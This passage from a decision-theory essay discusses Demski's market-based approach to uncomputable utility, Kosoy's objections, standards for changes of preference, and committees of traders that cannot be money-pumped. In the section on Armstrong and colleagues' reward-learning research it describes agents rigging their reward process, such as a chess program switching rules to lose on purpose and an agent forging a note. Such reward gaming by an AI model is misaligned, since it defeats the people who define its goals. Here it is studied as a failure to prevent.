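These trades rely on her quoting a probability as well as the three values. Her ranking of events alone doesn't determine a probability, because Bolker's theorem recovers probabilities and values from a ranking only up to a family of transformations. Suppose an agent gives A a probability of 0.5, values it at 1, and values "not A" at 0. We can multiply each event's probability by 0.75 + 0.5U, where U is the event's value, and divide its value by the same factor. The new numbers satisfy the averaging formula and rank all events as before, but the probability of A is now 0.625. A trader who had seen only the agent's ranking couldn't tell whether to treat 0.5 or 0.625 as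 her price for A. A market avoids this ambiguity by quoting probabilities and expected utilities separately.

### The button

Demski's main example against computable utility is a version of the procrastination paradox. An agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it has a utility of 10 regardless of the day, and never pressing it has a utility of −10. On each day, the agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it waits forever, it gets −10.

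No program can compute this utility, even though it is simple. We can write a complete history as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that computes utility from this string must output a value within any requested margin of the right answer and then halt, so it can read only finitely many digits. Suppose it outputs about −10 for the all-zero string after reading 1,000 digits. It will then output the same value for a history in which the agent presses the button on day 1,001, which is wrong by 20. If it instead reads until it finds a 1, it will never halt on the all-zero string.

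The expected utility, by contrast, is easy to update. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, 1/16 on day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing. After n days without a press, its probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), so its expected utility is −10 + 20/(1 + 2ⁿ).

| Days without a press | Chance of ever pressing | Expected utility |
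|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

The agent never needs to examine an infinite history. If it acts on these numbers, it will press the button at once, since pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth less. Demski uses this to show that an agent can coherently update its expectation of a quantity it could never compute. He doesn't claim that it solves the original paradox, which concerns an agent reasoning logically about its own future behaviour.

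The problem is harder when waiting brings some benefit. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 + n/10. On day 100, pressing is worth 20. If the agent is 99% sure that it will press on day 200 instead, and thinks that it will otherwise never press, waiting is worth 0.99 · 30 − 0.01 · 10 = 29.6, so it waits. On day 200, it may reason the same way about day 400. Demski accepts that an agent based on logical induction could go on like this forever, always confident that it would eventually press.

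There may be no trader who can exploit this confidence. Each day can prove only that the agent didn't press on that day, and no finite number of such proofs refutes "the agent will press some day". If "never" has a price of 0.01, a trader willing to risk 1 can hold at most 100 shares in it, so his possible gains and losses are both limited. Demski compares the agent's belief to a belief in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary whole number but don't contradict the axioms of arithmetic. In the worlds that support the agent's belief, the agent presses on a day with such a number.

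The agent's beliefs also violate countable additivity, the rule that the probability of "some day" must equal the sum of the probabilities of day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on. In the limit, each individual day has probability 0, but "some day" can still have a high probability. Demski is willing to give up the rule because an agent can't enforce it by checking finitely many of its beliefs.

Endless delay seems possible only if the benefit of waiting keeps growing. If the gains from waiting shrank towards zero, the market's price for "never" would still stay above some fixed minimum, because nothing ever refutes it. The risk of never pressing should eventually outweigh the gains, so the agent should press.

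### Utility shares

Demski then replaces the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms with a requirement from logical induction. An agent may change its expectations in any way, as long as those expectations are not too easily exploited. This matches his radical probabilism about belief. The agent no longer has a utility function, only a quantity about which it is uncertain.

Garrabrant and colleagues had already shown how a market can price such quantities. They call them logically uncertain variables, and define one as a formula that, according to the theory, picks out exactly one number. For simplicity, they take that number to lie between 0 and 1. The market's expectation of a quantity X on day n comes from its prices for n yes-or-no claims:

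Eₙ(X) = (1/n) · [Pₙ("X > 0") + Pₙ("X > 1/n") + … + Pₙ("X > (n − 1)/n")].

Say that on day 5, the market prices "X > 0" at 1, "X > 0.2" at 0.9, "X > 0.4" at 0.6, "X > 0.6" at 0.3 and "X > 0.8" at 0.1. The prices sum to 2.9, so the expectation of X is 2.9/5 = 0.58. A trader who buys a fifth of a share in each claim owns a bundle that pays roughly X. If X is 0.5, the first three claims are true and the bundle pays 0.6. On day n, the payment is within 1/n of X, so the bundles are more exact on later days.

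The quantity that is 1 if the agent ever presses the button and 0 otherwise is acceptable, even though no program could compute it from a full history. Its expectation is the price of "the agent presses the button some day". The reward that grows by 0.1 a day has no upper limit, so it is not acceptable unless the theory is extended.

A commenter asked Demski how traders who disagree about pulling a lever could ever settle the matter. Demski answered that they could either bet on whether the utility will fall within particular ranges, much as in the formula above, or trade utility shares directly on the market, buying them or selling them short.

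A utility share pays in the market's own money, so a trader who bets badly loses influence over future prices but doesn't become less happy. The initial division of money among the traders acts as a Bayesian prior. Information can enter the market in many forms, such as the utility of one imaginary example or a general statement about which things are better than others. Traders then adjust other prices to reflect its consequences.

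### Bets on actions, rewards and collector's items

The agent chooses an action by comparing conditional prices. Suppose utility shares trade at 0.62 if the agent pulls the lever and at 0.55 if it doesn't. The agent then pulls the lever, because 0.62 is the higher price. A trader who expected this to turn out badly and sold a share at 0.62 makes 0.22 if the utility is 0.4.

Suppose a trader thinks that leaving the lever alone would yield 0.9. He buys at 0.55 on condition that the agent doesn't pull, but the agent pulls and he gets his money back. Even if he was right, he earns nothing and gains no influence. If he lacks the money to push the price above 0.62 on his own, the agent may never find out whether he was right. Demski acknowledges that this arrangement gives feedback only on the action the agent takes. He suggests that this feedback might be enough to learn from under certain assumptions,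 or that people could supply judgments about the action not taken.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, address this problem for a related kind of agent, which faces a series of decisions and cannot work out all the relevant mathematics. They require the agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that deliver the high rewards they promise. If "leave the lever alone and you will get 0.9" is such a hypothesis, the agent has to keep trying it, however poor it looks at first. They also prove that such agents have other desirable properties, and they characterize the strategies that several of them can settle on when they play games against one another. This appears to be Demski's closest formal work to the proposal, but its agent receives a reward after each choice and can check a promise against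 it, whereas a utility share may pay late or never.

Utility shares can also handle rewards that arrive over time if each reward is treated as a partial payment. Suppose utility is half of the first day's reward plus a quarter of the second day's, an eighth of the third's and so on, with each reward between 0 and 1. A trader buys a share at 0.6, and the first day's reward is 1. He receives 0.5 and still owns the rest of the share, which can pay at most another 0.5. If the market now prices the rest at 0.1, he has broken even. He would profit at any higher price, so traders have reason to price in later rewards from the start.

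Demski also allows for shares that never pay out. He expects them to settle at some subjective price anyway, "like collector's items", and calls this fully subjective utility with no outside feedback. As in the table, traders would still correct a price for "either museum" that didn't fit the prices for the two separately. They would also make changes in value more coherent over time. It is much less clear what else the criterion would imply for such shares.

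A market like this prices expected utility, which depends on beliefs as well as tastes. Another commenter imagined a gambler with telekinetic powers who has bet on 6 but misreads the number as 9. She values the event "the ball lands on 9" highly and uses her powers to make it happen. When she notices her mistake, the value she gives that event drops sharply, although she wants the same thing as before. Jeffrey's model of preference change could classify this as learning because it gave every world a utility and those utilities hadn't changed, but without worlds there is no fixed list of utilities to check.

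Some people see this as an advantage. Ben Pace, a LessWrong contributor, reported that when he decides between a videogame and playing the piano, he only tries to picture what each would be like, and notices no further step of evaluating the picture. Another commenter found it more natural to ask separately how likely each outcome was and how good it was. Whichever describes human thinking better, a trader who sees the price of "the agent visits the Jurassic museum" fall from 0.9 to 0.5 can't tell from the price alone whether the agent has lost interest or learned that half the museum is closed.

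### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, wrote a critical review of the essay. She agreed that defining preferences in terms of physics is a problem, since an agent's understanding of physics may change. But she thought the Jeffrey–Bolker theory offered only a hint of a solution. Demski would have to specify the language in which the agent expresses events, give a rule for revising the values of those events after observations, and prove that such agents behave well. She believed he expected logical induction to supply all this, but he hadn't shown that it could.

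She also denied that solving the problem requires giving up utility functions. An agent's utility function could be defined over a world described in the terms it cares about, such as people, and the agent could later learn how people are made of particles. Her own research programme, infra-Bayesianism, replaces single probability distributions with sets of them. She pointed to a version of it that handles changes in physics while keeping a utility function, though with some restrictions on what the agent can value. Demski conceded much of this in later comments. He said he had wanted to make separate points about defining beliefs on events, defining utility on events, and allowing utilities that no program can compute. He had set up a false choice between accepting and rejecting the whole package for the sake of illustration.

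Kosoy's most technical objection concerns the button. Demski's agent could update its expectation easily because its probabilities for the different days followed a simple formula. Kosoy instead imagined that someone generates a random computer program by flipping coins at the beginning of time, and that the button goes down on day n exactly if the program halts after n steps. This process is easy to simulate day by day, and the probability of any finite run of days can be calculated. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute to arbitrary accuracy. Running more programs for longer raises a lower bound towards the true value, but there is no general way to tell how far the bound still has to rise. The expectation is therefore uncomputable, as the utility is.

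The objection correctly criticizes the essay's claim that expectations stay manageable when the utility function doesn't. It is weaker against the market version. A logical inductor could price this event every day, and the prices would converge. But a theory such as Peano arithmetic can prove only finitely many of the constant's binary digits, so nothing guarantees that the prices would converge to the right number. The agent's expected utility would be coherent but might remain wrong forever, just as the agent might remain wrong about whether it will ever stop procrastinating.

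Kosoy doubted that anyone needs such utilities. If tiny differences between histories can change utility a lot, there may be no best plan, as when pressing the button tomorrow is always better than pressing it today. She preferred to understand the simplest cases thoroughly before generalizing. Demski replied that he wanted to capture the widest possible range of unexploitable preferences, to avoid ruling out some that people have. Where no best plan exists, he hoped to prove a limit on the agent's mistakes, like the one logical induction has for beliefs, though he expected this to be harder for utility. He thought the extra generality would eventually help prove such limits, but admitted that he had done nothing to confirm this.

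They disagreed most sharply about how preferences change. Demski imagined someone trying to reconcile two pictures of the world. In one, from classical economics, only individuals have utility, and the market sets the rate at which one person's utility trades against another's. In the other, which he called the hippie ontology, people and things have good or bad energy. Averaging the two wouldn't help, because they are largely about different things. Reconciling them takes philosophical work, and Demski saw no reason to think this work ever ends with a fixed utility function, just as a logical inductor never finishes revising its prices.

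Kosoy asked why anyone should want to reconcile them. In her view, people's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time. How they change is a fact about people that an AI would have to learn, and she didn't expect it to follow from mathematical principles of rationality.

She is surely right that no such principle will predict the smoker's new aversion to cigarettes. But a standard for preference change only has to rule out some changes, and the logical induction criterion doesn't predict what a particular mathematician will conjecture next either. Her remark that people are only partly coherent is more awkward for Demski, because he chose unexploitability as his standard to avoid excluding human preferences. If some people's preferences are circular, a market that traders cannot exploit will exclude those preferences too.

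## Candidate trader standards for preference change, tested on hard cases

Demski allows for utility shares that pay out and for shares that never do. The difference matters for preference change, because traders can correct a lasting mistake only if something eventually pays them for it. One could also do without the shares and judge traders by how well the agent fares when it takes their advice. That makes three possible standards:

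- The settlement standard: the utility U of an outcome is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and feedback eventually proves or refutes "U > q" for every fraction q other than U itself. No efficient trader may exploit the agent's prices relative to that feedback.
- The price standard: U is a number between 0 and 1, but nothing ever proves or refutes "U > q" for any q between 0 and 1. No efficient trader may exploit the agent's prices.
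- The results standard: the agent makes a series of choices and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. It may not go on expecting more than it gets. It also may not go on rejecting efficiently computable advice that promises more, unless it has tried the advice and found that the promises fail.

The results standard paraphrases a criterion that Oesterheld and colleagues state for agents with limited computing power. The settlement and price standards apply the logical induction criterion to utility shares. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems are about belief, so their implications for preferences are inferences, not published results.

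### Feedback that the agent can steer

Let U be the worth of a bowl of ice cream to some agent, and suppose feedback eventually narrows it down to 0.3. Under the settlement standard, the price of "U > 0.25" must then approach 1 and the price of "U > 0.35" must approach 0. An agent who starts by valuing ice cream at 0.9 and an agent who starts at 0.1 both end up at 0.3. They may change their minds many times on the way, but they are revising estimates of a fixed quantity, which Jeffrey would call learning. Under the settlement standard, we can therefore tell which changes are corrections only by treating every change of preference as a change of belief.

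It also needs a source of verdicts. The obvious source is the agent's own later experience, but the agent can influence that experience and therefore the verdicts.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for artificial agents that learn what to pursue while already pursuing it. In its main example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and decides which career to value by asking one parent, whose answer is final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so she will get a reward of 10 if she comes to value banking and 1 if she comes to value medicine. She knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". Suppose also that asking her mother reduces her reward by 1, whichever career she ends up valuing.

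| | Asks mother | Asks father |
|---|---|---|
| Reward by a banker's values | 9 | 10 |
| Reward by a doctor's values | 0 | 1 |
| Values she ends up with | banker's | doctor's |
| Reward by the values she ends up with | 9 | 1 |

If she maximizes the bottom row, she asks her mother, even though asking her father is better by both a banker's values and a doctor's. Like the victim of a money pump, she accepts a sure loss, in her case to acquire values that are easier to satisfy.

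Armstrong and colleagues propose a condition that excludes this. Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let e(h) be the average of the reward functions the agent might learn from h, weighted by their probabilities. A learning process is unriggable if

Σₕ P(h | π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π the agent could follow, both at the outset and from any later point. The agent's actions may affect what it learns, but they may not shift the result it should expect. They prove that an agent maximizing reward under an unriggable process never accepts a loss like the child's. They also show that for every riggable process, some systematic relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent into such a loss. The two results play the same roles here as the Dutch book theorem and its converse do for probabilities.

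Under an unriggable process, the agent's expected reward function does not drift predictably, just as a logical inductor's prices have no expected net update. But the agent can still manipulate the process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays chess as white or black, and the program will be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white victory is one half under either rule, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

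Their stronger condition, uninfluenceability, requires facts about the environment to fix the reward function, so that the agent's actions can only reveal it. The child's process meets this condition if her parents are certain to agree. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, but she can still influence it. Whenever her parents disagree, her choice of whom to ask determines her career.

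In a simulation, an agent on a small grid could collect money, which a banker values at 10, or a stethoscope, which a doctor values at 1. Each move reduced its score by 0.1. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them, because without an answer it gave the banker's and doctor's values equal weight. It collected the money and scored 4.9 by these mixed values, but −0.1 by a doctor's. A comparison agent adopted the values the mother would name if asked, whether or not it asked her. It collected the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

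This comparison illustrates a general remedy, to define the agent's values by what it would have learned if it had followed some default course of action. For instance, one could tell an agent to maximize whatever reward people would have written down if they had never switched it on. The agent can still forge a note, but the forgery is no evidence of what they would have written. Someone has to choose the default in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. The difficulty is worse for human tastes, because eating ice cream is both how people find out whether they like it and one of the things that make them like it.

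### What an unsettled price still has to do

Under the price standard, the theory establishes that U is between 0 and 1, but nothing ever establishes its value. The trader who buys "U > 0.5" at 0.4 and sells it at 0.6 profits without the bet ever being settled, so she can exploit a price that keeps swinging between those levels. The price must therefore converge. "Logical Induction" extends the convergence theorem to expectations, so the agent's expectation of U, its valuation of ice cream, must also converge, even though no evidence will ever determine where.

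The market's expectation of U could converge to different values. Suppose a market's expectation of U converges to 0.8, and we replace U with 1 − U throughout. If the theory implies the same things about both quantities, every trader fares exactly as before, and the new market's expectation of U converges to 0.2. So if one of these valuations is acceptable in the long run, the other is too.

The price standard also allows a lasting shift, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether an agent meets the criterion. An agent can value ice cream at 0.2 for 10,000 days, switch to 0.8 the next day, and stay close to 0.8 from then on.

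The theorem that keeps the limiting prices of undecided sentences away from 0 and 1 also implies that an agent who meets the price standard can't become certain that ice cream is worthless. The price of "U > 0.9" can't fall to 0 in the limit, and if it settles at 0.05, the agent's valuation of ice cream can't end up below 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.045.

Someone with perfectly steady tastes also fails, because passing requires her to keep adjusting her prices forever. If a woman has always valued ice cream at exactly 0.6 and never doubted it, her price for "U > 0.7" is 0, and a trader can take free shares in it every day. She also fails if she spreads her probability over many possible values of U and never changes the spread. Claims about which half of the range from 0 to 1 contains U, then which quarter, then which eighth, form a branching tree, and the trader that Diffractor used against constant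 prices can exploit her by trading on those claims.

This is hard to accept as a requirement on tastes. It makes some sense for an undecided mathematical sentence, where confidence without proof looks dogmatic, but a person who likes ice cream to a certain degree doesn't seem overconfident about anything.

The trouble comes from treating "U > 0.7" as true or false when nothing will ever show which it is. The trader with the free shares never receives cash for them. She counts as exploiting the woman only because the definition values her shares in worlds where "U > 0.7" is true. The trader who buys at 0.4 and sells at 0.6 does collect cash. The requirement that valuations converge therefore has better support than the bans on certainty and constancy.

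Demski has looked at markets that drop this assumption. In *Market Logic II*, he considers what "and", "or" and "not" should mean for goods whose value can lie anywhere between $0 and $1, as a utility share's can. A trader who sells a good G short and sets aside a dollar as collateral holds a position worth $1 − G, which serves as "not G". A contract for "G or H" pays the higher of the two goods' values, and a contract for "G and H" pays the lower.

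If G is worth 30 cents in Demski's market, then "not G" is worth 70 cents, "G or not G" is also worth 70 cents, and "G and not G" is worth 30 cents. In classical logic the last two would be worth a dollar and nothing. In Demski's market, "G or not G" is always worth at least 50 cents, but not always a dollar. He also defines another "or" that adds the two values, up to a maximum of a dollar. This makes "G or not G" worth a dollar, but it also makes "G or G" worth 60 cents when G is worth 30. He tentatively calls the result a logic of vagueness, suited to informal ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

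Demski also argues that the usual Dutch book argument, which says the prices of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, assumes that someone will certainly settle the bet. Anyone who doubts that every statement is true or false has no reason to accept this assumption, and neither does someone who doubts that there is a fact about whether ice cream is worth more than 0.7 to her. Demski wrote the posts quickly and leaves open when such a market would come to treat its goods classically, so they don't yet provide a replacement for the price standard. But they support separating that standard's demand for convergence from the demands that depend on hypothetical worlds.

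### Judging advice by its results

The results standard avoids these questions by giving the agent a reward after every choice. In round t, the agent chooses an option, states an estimate eₜ of its reward, and receives a reward rₜ. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

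- It does not overestimate. For any margin, however small, there is a round after which the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far stays below that margin.
- It covers every hypothesis in a given class, such as the efficiently computable ones. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds. The sum of rₜ − hₜ over those tests must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis.

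Suppose that in each round, the agent can take a known sum xₜ or a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. The hypothesis "take the sum and get xₜ" is always right, so its record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least xₜ. If nobody can predict the digits efficiently, the bet pays more on average than the value in the hypothesis "take the bet and get 0.49", and the same holds for any other value below 0.5. The estimates must therefore rise to at least 0.5 as well. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least as high as its estimates. It can achieve this only by betting when xₜ is below 0.5 and taking the sum when xₜ is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

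Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose money, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance each round, so even unsuccessful ones can eventually afford to bid again. In round n, for example, the ith hypothesis might get 1/(n · i²). Each hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over time, while the total allowance per round shrinks towards 0. *Price recursion is the rational theory of reward* traces auctioning a "right to act" back to the classifier systems of the 1980s.

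Their result closest to the money pump concerns guaranteed payoffs. If in every round the agent could efficiently identify an option that is sure to pay at least Lₜ, its long-run average reward will be at least the average of Lₜ. For example, an agent that could always find an option sure to pay 0.5 will not average only 0.4 in the long run.

The results standard considers only rewards the agent receives. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and another pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that takes the 0.5 could always have "regrets", because the other option would have paid 1. But that option never pays anything to an agent that takes it, so the standard requires the agent to keep taking the 0.5.

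Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion has two limitations that matter for preferences. The rewards come from outside, so the criterion can't be used to judge whether a change in what the agent finds rewarding was reasonable. It is also myopic, because it requires the agent to take whatever brings the most reward in the present round, even if this worsens its later options. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could modify the criterion to also imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

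### Five changes of taste

Suppose a woman can have ice cream or soup. She always values soup at 0.5, but her value for ice cream moves between 0.2 and 0.8 in various ways.

| | Settlement standard | Price standard | Results standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single conversion | Passes if it ends at the settled value | Passes | Passes if her rewards changed too |
| Endless oscillation | Fails | Fails | Passes only if her rewards oscillate too |
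| Seasonal taste | Depends on what counts as one good | Depends on what counts as one good | Passes if her rewards follow the seasons |
| Foreseen corruption | Fails if it lasts, unless it also alters the feedback | Passes if it happens once | May be compulsory |
| Slow drift | Passes if it ends at the settled value | Passes unless it keeps turning back | Passes if her rewards drift too |

In the single conversion, she values ice cream at 0.8 until she is forty and at 0.2 after that. The price standard permits this change and would also permit the opposite one. It doesn't distinguish a change of preference after long reflection from one caused by a blow to the head.

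The results standard can judge more of this case, but only because it takes her rewards as given. Suppose ice cream still gives her a reward of 0.8 and she switches to soup for good. The hypothesis "eat ice cream and get 0.8" remains true, so she fails the standard by continuing to reject it. If the reward from ice cream has fallen to 0.2, the standard requires her to switch to soup. It doesn't cover whether her rewards should have fallen, although that is where her preference changed.

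Suppose her valuation of ice cream is 0.8 for half of each year and 0.2 for the other half, forever, and that ice cream is a single good with a single price. A trader can make 0.6 a year by buying at 0.2 and selling at 0.8, so both share-based standards reject the oscillation. Under the results standard, the verdict depends on her rewards. If they change with her valuation, she can earn 0.65 on average by eating ice cream while she values it at 0.8 and soup the rest of the year. Eating only one of them would earn her 0.5, so the standard requires her to alternate. If ice cream always rewards her with 0.8, alternating still earns 0.65, but she fails the standard because she could earn 0.8 by eating only ice cream.

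The nobleman who expects to lose his ideals is a case of foreseen corruption. Suppose the woman values ice cream at 0.2 and knows that an advertising campaign next month will permanently raise this to 0.8 without teaching her anything. A trader can buy a share from her now and sell it back after the campaign for a profit of 0.6. He can do this only once, so she passes the price standard. If a new product were advertised to her this way every month, the theorem about expected net updates would apply, and the gap between her present price and her expected later price would have to close. She could satisfy the standard either by learning to resist advertising or by valuing each product in advance as highly as the advertisements will make her value it.

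Unriggability doesn't help much here. If the campaign will reach her whatever she does, her actions can't shift the expected result, so the condition is met. It would exclude a case where she seeks out the advertisements because ice cream is cheap and she wants tastes that are easy to satisfy.

The results standard does worst on this case because it is myopic. Suppose she can take a drug that gives her 0.6 today but limits her to at most 0.1 tomorrow, after which she faces the same choice again. If she refuses it, she gets 0.5 and can choose again the next day. Taking the drug whenever she can gives her an average of 0.35 a day, less than the 0.5 she would get by always refusing. But she gets 0.6 every time she follows the hypothesis "take the drug and get 0.6", so the standard requires her to take it in nearly every round where she has the choice.

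Slow drift worries many people more than sudden conversion, because they may not notice it. The price standard doesn't depend on the speed of the change. If her valuation creeps up from 0.2 towards 0.8, it has to level off somewhere, since it can't exceed 1. A trader who puts all his money into shares at 0.2 and sells them at 0.8 quadruples it, but his gains end there, so she passes.

A drift fails only if it keeps reversing. Suppose her valuation is 0.8 on day 10, 0.2 on day 100, 0.8 on day 1,000, and so on, with each swing taking ten times as long as the last. By day 10,000 it is changing by less than 0.00001 a day, and nobody would call her fickle. She still fails because a trader can make 0.6 on every upward swing, although in a life of 30,000 days he would complete only one of these trades after day 100. The standard therefore rules out a pattern that no one could observe in a human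 life, while allowing someone's values to erode completely and permanently.

### One good or a new good every day

Endless oscillation and seasonal taste can produce the same record. If the woman's valuation of ice cream is 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter, a trader who treats ice cream as one good makes 0.6 a year by buying in winter and selling in summer. But most people would say she has a stable preference for ice cream in hot weather.

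To express this, we can give each bowl its own utility, so that U₁ is the worth of a bowl eaten on day 1, U₂ is the worth of a bowl eaten on day 2, and so on. A trader who buys a share in a January bowl can't sell it as a share in a July bowl. Each bowl's price must still converge, but the prices of different bowls can converge to different values, so the woman meets the standard.

The price standard still constrains her. Suppose she ends up pricing each claim of the form "the bowl on 1 July of year n is worth more than 0.5" at 0.9 when its summer comes. Garrabrant and colleagues' preemptive learning theorem implies that for large enough n, her price for the nth claim must already be close to 0.9 or higher on day n, long before year n. Their persistence of knowledge theorem implies that if the limiting prices also approach 0.9, the price of the nth claim must stay close to 0.9 from day n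 onwards. So her tastes can change with the seasons, but she cannot keep undervaluing July's ice cream every January.

This seems right, but splitting the goods can leave the standard ruling out almost nothing. The stamp collector who reverses her preference every day could say that a stamp on Monday and the same stamp on Tuesday are different goods. The collector who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A could say that "A when the alternative is B" is a different good from "A when the alternative is C". Neither would then have inconsistent preferences about any single good.

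In logical induction, the theory behind the deductive process determines which goods are the same. If its axioms imply that U₁ = U₂ = U₃ and so on, a trader can safely buy one day's bowl and sell another's. If they don't, he can't do so safely. Whoever writes the axioms therefore decides, before any trading, whether seasonal taste is a mistake. The results standard also settles this in advance, because it gives every round its own reward and does not test whether July's bowl and January's are the same good.

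Trade in physical goods sometimes offers an answer. A tub of ice cream that keeps for a year is the same tub in January and July. If the woman sells it for 0.2 in January and buys it back for 0.8 in July, she loses 0.6 for nothing. She could have avoided this without changing her tastes by recognizing in January that she would want the tub in July. Her price for the tub should therefore stay steady as her appetite changes, apart from the cost of storage.

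This suggests separating goods by when the outcome happens, not by when the agent evaluates it. Ice cream in July and ice cream in January are then different goods, but ice cream in July is the same good whether the agent values it in January or in July. The rule permits seasonal taste but not the nobleman's change of mind, because he changes his mind about a single event, the transfer of his land to the peasants. Arntzenius makes the same distinction in his example of bananas and oranges.

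However, the rule settles only the question of dates, and the agent may care about some of an outcome's many other features. If "ice cream on a day when I feel like it" is as acceptable a description of an outcome as "ice cream on a hot day", the agent can defend almost any sequence of trades. Ruling out such descriptions requires judging which differences between outcomes are worth caring about, which is already a judgment about which preferences are reasonable.

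## Groups of traders that cannot be pumped yet have no fixed utility function

Rabinowicz's married couple lose money because either spouse can trade away their shared property without asking the other. If every trade had needed both spouses' consent, the wife would have refused her husband's swap.

A group that trades only with its members' consent is hard to exploit, yet its behavior may not fit any single utility function. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents* drew attention to this. It undermines the common inference that anything must be maximizing a utility function if nobody can pump money out of it.

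### A committee with two vetoes

Suppose Ann and Ben share a pizza. They change the topping only if at least one of them prefers the new one and neither prefers the old one. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Ann and Ben both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they will trade mushroom for pepperoni. Ann vetoes every swap to anchovy, and Ben vetoes every swap away from it.

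No dealer can lead them through a losing cycle of swaps. Each swap they accept raises at least one of the two utilities and lowers neither, so it raises their sum. A series of swaps therefore can't bring them back to the topping they started with. Charging fees doesn't help the dealer. If both of them dislike paying, having the same topping and less money is worse for both, and they accept no swap that makes either of them worse off.

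The topping they end up with depends on the one they start with. If someone keeps offering them all three, they will move from mushroom to pepperoni and stay there, but if they start with anchovy they will keep it. The order of the offers can matter too. If they start with a plain pizza, which both like least, and the first offer is anchovy or pepperoni, they will accept it and keep it.

No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. The pair never swap anchovy and pepperoni in either direction, which suggests that the two have equal utility. The same reasoning would make anchovy and mushroom equal, and therefore pepperoni and mushroom equal too. But the pair always swap mushroom for pepperoni.

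An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley explains in *There are no coherence theorems*. Someone who is indifferent between two options will prefer either of them once it comes with a small bonus. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her lost wedding album may still have no preference when someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. An agent with such gaps has incomplete preferences, which violate the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms.

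*Why Subagents* argues that a single agent with incomplete preferences acts like a committee, provided that it has finitely many options and its preferences contain no cycles. To construct the committee, we list every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences and give each one to a member. The members then agree unanimously only where the agent has a preference. A few members are often enough. If an agent prefers pepperoni to mushroom and has no other preference among the three toppings, it needs one member who ranks anchovy first and one who ranks it last, like Ben and Ann.

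### A market with no representative agent

Wentworth came to this subject partly through finance. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he recalls wondering what a financial market's utility function was, since nobody can easily extract money from one. He concluded that even an ideal market generally has none, because the rates at which it will trade depend on which members hold the wealth. He imagines a market that goes from 100 shares each of Apple and Google to 150 of each. It might then be willing to trade the two stocks at two to one or at one to one, depending on how it got there.

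He gives no numerical example, but two traders are enough for one. Suppose Ann always keeps 80% of her wealth in Apple and 20% in Google, while Ben does the reverse. Between them they own 100 shares of each.

| Ann's share of the wealth | Ann's holdings | Ben's holdings | Price of one Apple share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 66.7 Apple, 11.1 Google | 33.3 Apple, 88.9 Google | 0.67 Google shares |
| 1/2 | 80 Apple, 20 Google | 20 Apple, 80 Google | 1 Google share |
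| 2/3 | 88.9 Apple, 33.3 Google | 11.1 Apple, 66.7 Google | 1.5 Google shares |

If an outsider offers 1.25 Google shares for an Apple share, the pair will accept when they have equal wealth and refuse when Ann has two thirds of the total, even though their combined holdings and individual tastes are the same in both cases.

In economics, a "representative agent" is a single agent whose choices or preferences stand in for those of a whole group. In 1953, W. M. Gorman showed that for a group's total demand to depend only on prices and total income, and not on how its members divide that income, they must all spend an extra dollar in the same way. Ann would put 80 cents of an extra dollar into Apple and Ben would put in 20, so moving a dollar from Ben to Ann changes the pair's total demand. In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that a group's demand can lack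 basic kinds of consistency that every member's demand has.

Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, ask when a representative agent can have the same type of utility function as the people it represents. If each person has their own allocation x, they prove that everyone's utility must have the form

V(x; a) = c · x + h(a),

where a describes the person's type and c is the same for everyone. Each extra unit of a good must therefore be worth the same to everybody, however much they already have. This excludes anyone averse to risk, and with them most of the utility functions that economists use.

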